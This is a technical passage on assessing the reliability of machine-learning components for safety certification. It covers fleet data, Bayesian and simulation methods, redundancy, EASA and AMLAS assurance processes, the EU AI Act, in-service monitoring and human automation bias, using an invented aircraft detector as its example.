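Early fleet data were too limited to show whether autonomous cars had a lower injury rate than human drivers. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. That is 154 injury crashes per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19 to 556. The human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles is well inside that interval, although the measures differ slightly because one crash can injure several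 people. Blanco and colleagues, cited by Kalra and Paddock, reached a similar conclusion. They found signs of fewer crashes with only property damage but could not compare injuries or deaths.

Trained drivers sat behind the wheel on almost all of those miles, ready to take over. Counting only actual crashes therefore measures the car and the driver together. Developers can replay each takeover to estimate what the car would have done alone, but the result then depends on a simulation.

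On the same assumption of continuous driving, a larger fleet of 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in six months. Even 100 million miles without a death would only rule out rates above 3 per 100 million, nearly three times the human rate. But a fleet can accumulate miles quickly only after someone has allowed it on the road, and its developers may change the software several times while it does. Fleet data are therefore better suited to deciding whether to expand or withdraw a deployment than to approving the first one. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

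### Conservative Bayesian inference

One way to reduce testing is to count evidence from before the test, such as experience with similar products. Bayesian inference does this by expressing that evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

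Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of the assessor's beliefs, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains. For example, the assessor might be 80% confident that the failure rate is below a certain value. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement but gives the most pessimistic answer.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most p₀, where p₀ is larger than ε. The most pessimistic prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p₀. After n demands without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

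θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ]

For a claim of one failure in 1,000 and a prior statement about one in 10,000, reaching 95% takes the following number of failure-free demands:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000 | Demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 94% | 215 |

Prior confidence greatly reduces the testing needed only when the assessor is already nearly convinced. If the assessor is 80% confident that a system fails less than once in ten billion hours, a claim of one failure in a billion hours still needs 1.7 billion hours of testing. With 94% confidence, it needs 214 million hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, however, suggests that relatively high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible for vehicles.

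Without those tests, the assessor has to assume that earlier evidence justifies θ for this particular component. Littlewood and Strigini show how difficult θ is to justify. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor started with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%. But a use counts as a success only if the product demonstrably reached the very high reliability in question, which nobody could test. An assessor may also learn little about one network from experience with another that had different training data.

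Newer versions of the method address retraining and gradual deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that counts safe operation before a software change as evidence for the new version, assuming the change was an improvement. For a retrained network, developers would have to support that assumption separately, since the network can become more accurate on average but perform worse in haze.

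*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* also describes "confidence bootstrapping", which limits each stage of a deployment to a period for which the evidence predicts safe operation. Short periods are easier to justify. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without one, compared with 50% for another 1,000. But this approach exposes people to some risk while the evidence is still limited.

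### Simulating rare failures more often

Kalra and Paddock list simulation and accelerated testing among the alternatives to driving more miles. A simulator can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur in use, and the evaluator can then correct for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If a situation x has probability q(x) in actual use and g(x) in the simulator, each result gets the weight q(x)/g(x), and the estimated failure rate is

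p ≈ (1/n) Σ [q(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)] × zᵢ

where zᵢ is 1 if the component fails on simulated demand i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one demand in 100,000 involves an aircraft approaching from directly in front of a low sun. The evaluator simulates 10,000 demands and uses this situation in half of them, so each of those gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If the network fails on 100 of these 5,000 demands, they add 100 × 0.00002/10,000 to the estimated failure rate, or one failure in five million demands. Ordinary testing would need about 500 million demands to produce 100 failures of this kind.

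The other 5,000 simulated demands limit the overall claim. Even if the network handles all of them correctly, they only show that its failure rate in ordinary conditions is below about one in 1,670. That bound is 3,000 times the contribution from the low sun. Importance sampling measures a known danger efficiently, but it can't rule out unknown ones.

Here the simulator and the assumed frequencies replace the missing tests. If low-sun encounters are ten times as common as assumed, their contribution to the failure rate is ten times as high. The simulated images must also cause the same failures as real ones. A network's output may depend on how the simulator draws glare, while the rules might depend only on the movement of a spot. Developers could compare failure rates on matched real and simulated clips, but the rarest situations have the fewest real clips.

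### Splitting the claim across situations

An evaluator can also divide the operational design domain into situations and make a separate claim for each. If hazy encounters at sunset make up 1% of all demands, a 2% failure rate in them adds 0.02 percentage points to the total. Showing that their failure rate is no higher than 2% takes 149 failure-free demands, which testers can collect by flying on hazy evenings. Splitting doesn't help if every situation has to meet the original limit. Eight situations with a limit of one failure in 1,000 need eight tests of 2,995 demands, or about 24,000 in all.

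Herd, Kelly and Trapp (August 2026), in *CUBICS*, present a framework for this kind of estimate. It can use data from shadow mode, in which a component processes real inputs but has no control over the vehicle. For each situation, the framework counts r successes and s failures and converts them into a degree of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The expected success rate is

E = (r + aW)/(r + s + W)

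where a is the assumed success rate before any data and W is the weight of that assumption. Herd and colleagues set W to 2 and normally a to 0.5, so the starting assumption counts as much as two observations. The uncertainty is W/(r + s + W). If the system isn't sure which situation it is in, it divides each result between the possibilities. A failure that occurred in rain with 80% probability adds 0.8 failures to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The framework then combines the situations according to how often they occur.

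In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles and stayed less certain for rare situations. The team then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. They counted how many of the people in the images it found:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
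|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall rate does not show how poorly the component performed in fog. The fog estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 22 people, but its 95% confidence interval, about 8% to 45%, is still below the overall rate. People in the same image are not independent cases, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Even so, detecting a serious weakness takes much less data than showing that a component almost never fails.

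Combining the results for each situation gave the same average success rate as pooling all the images, but 21 times the uncertainty. Herd and colleagues take this as a sign that pooling can be overconfident, but whether it is depends on the claim. If the images are a random sample of independent cases from actual use, the pooled interval is correct for the average, however much the success rate varies between situations. Extra uncertainty is appropriate if the future mix of situations may differ from the mix in the images. Either way, the separate results are needed to decide where the detector may operate.

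The framework assumes that the failure rate is constant within each situation, that the situations are identified correctly, and that the list of them is complete. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night, and that old data keep their full weight even if performance drifts. With many conditions, many situations have almost no data, so the starting assumption determines the estimate. For example, the detector missed the truck in the only image of a truck on a foggy night, yet the expected success rate for that situation was 33%. The test covered a single component whose average success rate was far below any safety-critical requirement, so it shows how to organise evidence but not how to demonstrate high reliability.

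### Redundancy and independent failures

A system can combine several versions of a component and act on the majority's answer. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions. If they fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system's failure probability is then about one in 100 million per hour, and testing each version separately to support that figure is almost feasible. If the versions don't fail independently, the same individual failure rates are consistent with a system failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour.

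The assumption that failures are independent replaces the missing tests here, but experiments have contradicted it. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version.

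Suppose two versions of the aircraft detector each miss 1% of aircraft in normal conditions and 40% in low sun, and 5% of encounters happen in low sun. Each version then misses 2.95% of aircraft overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives a 0.09% chance that both miss the same aircraft. Even if their misses are independent within each condition, the actual chance is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.81%, about nine times as high.

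Choosing versions from different model families may reduce the overlap. The network and the hand-written rules had different weaknesses in the tests on difficult clips. But the ensemble and the rules use the same spot-finding program, so both miss any aircraft that it overlooks. All three versions also depend on one camera, so dirt on its lens could affect them all.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that separately developed versions can be expected to bring some gain in reliability. To claim a specific gain, an evaluator has to measure how often the versions fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, even though they happen about a thousand times as often as they would if the versions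 failed independently.

An evaluator can avoid the assumption by testing the combination as a single component. To claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands, the evaluator again needs 2,995 failure-free demands. For stricter requirements, designers can rely less on any one piece of software. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry that barred safety cases from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower overall risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

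## From requirement to certificate, step by step

Before certifying a component, an authority has to look at the test results and know where the requirement came from, whether the test recordings match the intended use, and whether the software on the aeroplane is the software the evaluators tested. EASA sets learning assurance objectives for each of these points and arranges them in a sequence called the W-shaped process.

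The W-shaped process came out of a 2020 project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning avionics. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) reports that a second project worked out the later steps, using Daedalean's visual traffic detector as the example. In the usual V-shaped process, developers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests of the code, the parts and the whole system. The W-shaped process goes down and up twice. Developers first prepare data, train a model and verify it. They then turn the trained model into onboard software, which EASA calls the inference model, and verify that too. The surrounding system still goes through the usual V-shaped process.

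*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a second method, AMLAS, from the University of York. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument that it achieved its purpose. These arguments form part of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The two methods cover much of the same work, but EASA's starts from a list of objectives, while AMLAS starts from the safety argument.

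For the invented aircraft detector, most steps are the same whichever team built it:

| Step | Same for all three versions | Depends on the model family |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function and hazard analysis | Everything | Nothing |
| Operational design domain | The stated conditions | Which unlisted conditions are most likely to cause trouble |
| Reliability target | Limits on misses and false alarms | Nothing |
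| Data requirements | The recordings for the independent test | The network and the ensemble also need training data |
| Training | A record of every version and every change | Training settings, or reviews of hand-written code |
| Independent test | Recordings, scoring and pass mark | Additional proofs, inspections or traces |
| Integration | Delay, display and camera mounting | How much rounding on the onboard computer matters |
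| Assurance case | The main claims | The evidence about how the model works |
| Decision | Conditions attached to the approval | Which software guidance applies |
| Monitoring | Misses, false alarms and flight conditions | Whether a fix means retraining or editing a rule |

### From intended function to reliability target

The developers first write down the detector's intended function, which is to warn the pilot of nearby traffic. The detector does not steer the aeroplane, and the pilot must still look out.

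The hazard analysis then lists how this function could fail and the consequences. The detector could miss an aircraft, warn too late, raise so many false alarms that the pilot ignores it, or freeze while the display still shows "clear". Suppose the analysis puts a missed aircraft at Level C, the middle of the five levels in DO-178C. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) gives the same level for Daedalean's traffic detectors. The route that Dmitriev and colleagues proposed for frozen networks goes no higher than Level D, so the network's team needs learning assurance.

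The reliability target follows from the hazard analysis. Suppose the aeroplane meets another on a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours, and a pilot without a warning fails to see half of these aircraft in time. The safety assessment allows one such failure in a million flight hours. If a warned pilot always avoids the other aircraft, the detector's miss rate m has to satisfy

0.0001 × 0.5 × m ≤ 0.000001, so m ≤ 2%

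The 2% limit assumes that the pilot and the detector miss aircraft independently, but haze makes aircraft harder for both to see. If pilots overlook 80% of the aircraft that the detector misses, the limit falls to 1.25%. The calculation is the same for every model family, but an authority that accepts 2% also accepts an assumption about how pilots behave.

### Data requirements

AMLAS requires developers' data for the operational design domain to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the detector, relevant data come from the same type of camera at the permitted heights. Complete data cover all the listed conditions, and accurate data have correct labels. Balanced data contain enough examples of each condition, so that gliders don't appear only in clear air.

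Completeness is the hardest to show. Three bands of visibility, four backgrounds, three positions of the sun and five types of aircraft give 180 combinations. The 1,000 staged encounters in the evaluation plan would supply five or six of each, too few for a separate claim about any one combination. The developers must therefore argue that some combinations are alike, for example that a glider over forest is about as hard to detect as a glider over fields. Whether that is true may depend on the model family, because a network responds to texture in the background, whereas the rules respond only to the spots that the fixed program finds.

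AMLAS separates development data, internal test data and verification data. The third team trains nothing, but it has to respect the same separation.

### Training and the independent test

Learning assurance covers the training procedure as well as the model it produces. Suppose the first team trains its network five times with different random starting values, and the five networks miss 7, 8, 9, 8 and 26 of 1,000 aircraft in the internal test. Even if the team freezes the best network, the fifth result matters if it plans to retrain later, because it shows that the procedure sometimes produces a much worse network. The ensemble's team can run the same check. The third team has no random starting values, so its nearest equivalent is to have a second programmer review the code.

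An evaluator who took no part in development then runs the frozen versions on the verification data. As calculated earlier, a version passes if it misses at most 12 of 1,000 aircraft. Suppose the network misses 8, the ensemble 11 and the rules 31. Most of the aircraft the rules missed crossed the frame quickly, so the team that built the rules writes a new one and asks for another test.

The evaluator needs new recordings for this and should count the attempts. A version with a true miss rate of exactly 2% has about a 4% chance of passing one such test, but about an 11% chance of passing at least one of three. An authority could set a stricter pass mark for each repeat, or require the team to explain why its change should help before seeing any new results.

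### Moving the model onto the aeroplane

Developers often reduce numerical precision when they move a network to a small onboard computer. Storing each weight in 8 bits leaves only 256 possible values, so the deployed model differs slightly from the trained one. If the evaluator tested the model before this change, the developers have to run both versions on the same recordings and explain every difference. Rounding matters less for the ensemble and the rules, although it can still move a measurement across a threshold.

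Integration can also expose delays that no test of the labels would find. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 180 km/h each approach each other at 100 metres per second, so they meet 30 seconds after they are 3 km apart. The detector labels ten-second stretches and may take another second to produce a label. If the other aircraft comes within range at the start of a stretch, the pilot may get the warning 11 seconds later, with 19 seconds left to find it, decide and turn. All three versions would have this delay even if they never missed an aircraft. The developers might have to shorten the stretches, which would change the task and require new tests.

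### The methods that MLEAP tried

The steps above say what developers must show, but not always how. EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project, MLEAP, to find workable methods. Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, a French company that makes tools for checking AI models, carried it out over two years and finished in May 2024. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report*, the team used three aviation tasks:

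- transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target word error rate of 10% whatever the noise, accent or speed
- finding lightning strikes and dents on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%
- reproducing the lookup tables of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system with a learned model

For data, the team reviewed more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. It tried the most promising methods on small practice sets, then larger ones, and finally the aviation data. The methods gave some useful information about tables and images, but not about speech. Few were designed to measure completeness or representativeness directly, and none could isolate even some of these factors. The team still found them helpful for organising an assessment, but an expert has to interpret the results. For the aircraft detector,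 this means that no available tool can determine on its own whether the recordings represent the domain.

The second question was whether good results carry over to unseen data. Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback initial regulatory guidance machine learning algorithms aircraft systems* (2021) quotes EASA as calling this the main challenge. Researchers address it with generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can be on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest applies to a model chosen from a finite set of H possible models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

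true error ≤ training error + √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of independent training examples. Suppose n is one million and δ is 5%. A model stored in 1,000 bits is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, and the formula adds 1.9 percentage points to its training error. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each is one of 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the formula adds more than 300 points, which is no limit at all.

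MLEAP tested more refined bounds and had a similar difficulty. The bounds could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep ones. Patterns also varied between architectures, and some measures based on the size of the weights got worse as generalisation improved. The consortium recommends adding statistical tests, simulation, conformal prediction and analysis of individual errors. It also warns that a figure such as 95% accuracy means little until developers know how the other 5% of cases are distributed.

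The consortium compared three kinds of method for assessing robustness. Statistical tests suit most properties but sample only a small part of the possible inputs. Formal methods give stronger results, but mostly about small regions around chosen inputs. Field trials and expert judgement are practical but give less confidence, and the consortium suggests them for applications of low criticality. It recommends combining all three.

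EASA (2024) said that early findings had already gone into the second issue of its concept paper, and that the final report would support its rulemaking and work on industry standards. Formal verification has since reached larger networks, as the 2026 verification competition showed, though its proofs still cover only limited changes. Progress on representativeness is harder to see. EASA's September 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask applicants how they ensured their data were representative, but it doesn't name a method that would establish whether they were.

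### The assurance case

An assurance case connects the results of the individual steps. For the network, the main claim might be that the detector is acceptably safe as a warning aid within its domain. It would rest on five others:

- A miss rate of 2% is low enough, given how pilots behave without a warning.
- The verification recordings represent flights within the domain.
- The network misses at most 2% of aircraft, because it missed 8 of 1,000.
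- The installed software behaves like the software the evaluator tested.
- The operator will notice if any of these claims stops being true.

Only the evidence for the third and fourth claims depends much on the model family. Setting the claims out this way also shows where the case is weakest, which for the detector is probably the second claim. MLEAP found no method for that claim that works without expert judgement.

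A well-organised argument can still be wrong. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had missed the dangers involved, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An authority can reduce this risk by having someone outside the development team look for reasons each claim might be false.

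### What process evidence is worth

Much of the material in such a case records what developers did, such as reviewing the labels, logging training runs and separating the teams. One objection is that these records don't show reliability, since a careful team can still produce a poor detector.

The objection holds for process evidence taken alone. Suppose half of all submitted detectors meet the 2% limit, and the team completed every process objective for 90% of the detectors that meet it and 60% of those that don't. A complete set of records then raises the probability that a detector meets the limit only from 50% to 60%. Nobody has measured these percentages for learned components, so an authority could not say how much a given objective should count.

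Test results are much stronger evidence, if the test is sound. Suppose good detectors miss 0.8% of aircraft, bad ones miss 2.5%, and a detector passes if it misses 12 or fewer in 1,000. A good detector has about a 94% chance of passing, and a bad one about 0.3%. If a detector had a 50% chance of being good before the test, passing would raise that to more than 99%.

But the test may be unsound. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developers had seen the recordings, in which case any detector would pass. The probability after a pass is then only 90%. Records showing that the recordings stayed with the evaluator might reduce that chance to 1%, which would bring the probability back to nearly 99%. Process evidence is most useful when it supports the test in this way, as it also does by showing that the recordings match actual use or that nobody changed the software afterwards.

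This reply works for a limit of 2%, which can be tested with 1,000 encounters. No feasible test exists for a limit of one failure in a billion hours, so the process evidence has no test to support and the objection still stands. Learning assurance therefore seems a reasonable basis for approving a warning aid, but a weak one for approving a learned component whose failure alone could destroy an airliner.

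### The decision, and the rules available so far

The authority can approve the detector, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as daylight use only. The authority normally follows the work as it proceeds. AIN describes four audits that the regulators carry out in stages for Daedalean's products.

Europe has no finished rules on AI in aviation yet for this decision. Comments on the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September, according to AVweb. The second proposal was planned for 2026, according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper is also unfinished. EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August 2026 and describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

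In the meantime, EASA can apply its guidance to one product at a time through special conditions, which are requirements written for a product that existing rules don't adequately cover. EASA's 2023 roadmap states that certification projects were already using the concept papers this way.

Developers are also waiting for an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which the American standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing together. It is meant to describe a development process that authorities could accept, much as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software. In March 2024, EASA described the standard as still in preparation and planned to use it to help complete its own list of acceptable methods. EASA's September 2026 overview doesn't mention the standard.

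The real product closest to the invented detector is PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne. It looks for aircraft, drones and birds in camera images. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* says that Avidyne applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate the approval at the same time. The expected date then moved several times:

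| Source | Status or forecast |
|---|---|
| Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* | Certification expected by early 2025 |
| AIN, June 2025 | Two of four audits complete, certification expected by the end of 2025 |
| AOPA, an American pilots' association, October 2025 | Certification still under way |
| EASA's AI programme manager, as reported by CAPA | A traffic detection system, not named, possibly certified early in 2026 |

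None of these reports records an approval. The delay is weak evidence about the detector's quality, because the applicant and the authorities were working out the method as they went.

Approval has come sooner in airport security. SeeTrue (2026), which makes baggage-screening software, announced in January that its detector of prohibited items had passed the common European testing programme for security equipment. It has a mode in which staff see a bag's image only if the software raises an alarm. The press release gives no detection rates. The approval covers security equipment, not the safety of an aircraft's design, so it offers little guidance on certifying a detector in a cockpit.

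### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no numerical limits, but providers must state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The aircraft detector's provider might therefore report in the handbook that the detector missed 8 of 1,000 aircraft in staged encounters, and list the test conditions.

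For robustness, Article 15 requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers can achieve with backup systems, among other means. Providers must also prevent systems that continue to learn from reinforcing their own biased outputs. Where appropriate, they must protect against attacks such as tampering with training data or designing inputs that cause mistakes. These requirements are the same for neural networks and tree ensembles.

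Article 15 also requires the European Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Act thus requires an appropriate level of accuracy but leaves much of the measuring to others. As a metrology laboratory, LNE is one of the bodies that could help.

The Act applies to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. The detector's developers would therefore deal with Article 15 through aviation rules and would not need a separate approval under the Act. EASA's rulemaking plan lists regulations it may have to amend, including those on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes.

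In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Aviation comes under Article 108, so when Article 15 applies to the detector depends on when the aviation rules are ready, not on either date alone.

### Monitoring in service

Approval depends on assumptions that may stop being true, so the operator has to keep checking them. When height, visibility or the state of the lens falls outside the operational design domain, the onboard monitor should show the pilot that the detector is unavailable instead of leaving the display at "clear". The monitor can also fail, so the developers have to include it in the hazard analysis and test it.

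The operator can also look for changes in the miss rate across the fleet. Misses are hard to count in flight, but transponder signals reveal some of them. Suppose the fleet records 1,000 encounters a month with aircraft that carry transponders, and the operator investigates whenever the detector misses 30 or more. If the true miss rate is 2%, chance alone triggers an investigation in about one month in 50. If the rate rises to 4%, the operator notices within a month about 95% of the time. If it rises to 3%, the operator has only about a 50% chance of noticing in any one month.

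The transponder count misses drones, gliders and other aircraft without transponders. This is a serious gap, because Daedalean says PilotEye is meant to detect these aircraft, for which other warning systems are of little help. An operator could fill part of the gap by having people review a random sample of video. But if one stretch in 200 contains an aircraft and most of those aircraft carry transponders, reviewers would watch many hours to find each one that doesn't.

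### Updates after approval

Suppose monitoring shows that the detector misses too many aircraft over snow, and the first team retrains its network with winter recordings. Under EU aviation rules, an approved design organisation can accept minor changes to an approved design itself, but major changes normally go to EASA. A team that edits one hand-written rule can trace which functions the edit affects and may have to repeat only some of the tests. The first team has retrained the whole network, so it can't limit its tests to snow. The ensemble's team has nearly the same problem if it regrows all 300 trees.

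The US regulator of medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lets manufacturers seek approval for some changes in advance. They do this through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA describes in its guidance of December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the planned modifications, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other significant changes still need one. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment.

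A plan for the aircraft detector might allow retraining with new recordings from the same camera if the new version misses at most 12 of 1,000 fresh encounters and does no worse in haze than the old one. The plan would not cover night flying or a different camera. It would not conflict with EASA's position on systems that keep learning during operation, because each version would stay frozen between releases. EASA's September 2026 paper includes change management in the evidence authorities should expect, but it doesn't describe a plan approved in advance.

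Such plans suit medicine better in one respect, because a hospital can often compare a device's output with a later diagnosis, whereas the detector's operator rarely learns of a miss. In both fields, a plan approved once may lead to many releases, and the chance of wrongly passing at least one version grows with each test. If the team produced a version at the 2% limit every month, each would have only a 4% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passed within a year would be about 39%.

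If each version may miss up to half a percentage point more than the one before it, ten updates could add five points to the miss rate without breaking the plan. The authority can prevent this by testing every release against the original limit and the first approved version, on recordings that no earlier release has used.

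## Measuring a human and a machine as one system

The detector's 2% limit depends on how often pilots overlook an aircraft when no warning comes. An authority can measure this only by testing pilots and the detector together. The evaluator treats the human and the machine as one unit, called the joint system, and counts its failures. For the aircraft detector, a joint miss is an aircraft that the pilot fails to notice in time, with or without a warning.

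### Why the two miss rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose the detector misses 2% of aircraft and a pilot flying without it misses 10%. (The earlier figure of one half applied to aircraft on a collision course, which are harder to see because they hardly move across the windscreen.) If the misses are independent, the detector and the pilot both miss 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of aircraft. If the pilot instead overlooks half of the aircraft that the detector misses, they both miss 0.02 × 0.50 = 1%, five times as many.

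Testing the detector and the pilot separately can't show how often both miss the same aircraft. In 1,000 encounters, the detector misses 20 aircraft and the pilot misses 100. The pilot's 100 might include all of the detector's 20 or none of them, so the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%. Comparing the two lists of missed aircraft would narrow this range, but the pilot's list comes from flights without a detector, and having one may change how carefully the pilot looks out.

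The pilot may also fail to act on a correct warning. The full calculation is

joint miss rate = m × a + (1 − m) × b

where m is the detector's miss rate, a is the share of those missed aircraft that the pilot also overlooks, and b is the share of detected aircraft that the pilot still fails to notice in time. The 1% above assumes that b is zero. If b is 1%, the joint miss rate rises to 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.98%. Tests of the detector alone measure only m.

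Even m can depend on the human. In *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and an AI model assessed the images. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operators' biopsy recommendations were no better after they saw the model's output (69.2% correct, against 69.8% before), although five patients are too few for a general conclusion. A pilot likewise determines what the detector's camera captures, for example by climbing steeply with the nose above the traffic.

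### Shared difficulty

Haze can make the pilot and the detector miss the same aircraft, just as low sun did with two versions of the detector. Suppose 10% of encounters happen in haze, where the detector misses 11% of aircraft and an unaided pilot misses 55%. In clear air, they miss 1% and 5%. The overall miss rates are still 2% and 10%, but if misses are independent within each condition, the detector and pilot both miss 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.55 = 0.65% of aircraft. This is more than three times the 0.2% expected if their misses were independent overall.

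Radiologists find some breast cancers at screening, while others, called interval cancers, are diagnosed before the next screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial model that scores mammograms. The newer version improved only on the cancers that radiologists had already found. It gave its highest score to 93.5% of those, up from 87.1% with the older version, and to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before.

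These figures overstate how far the model and the radiologists make the same mistakes, because some interval cancers were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found no abnormality in 68.9% of them. A high score also doesn't always lead a radiologist to the cancer. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 interval cancers, the model marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11.

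### Over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a pilot turns away from an aircraft that isn't there. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when a pilot stops scanning the sky because the display shows "clear".

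*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the first kind. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

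| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. Warnings may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

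Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan received six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group's advice was free of errors, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the effect on those who did was probably larger, perhaps 20 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence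 of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy below it.

The same review reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to check. The aircraft detector's "clear" label is harder to check than its "traffic" label, because the pilot has to search the whole field of view instead of looking for one aircraft. Over-reliance may therefore be worse when the detector outputs "clear", and those cases determine a.

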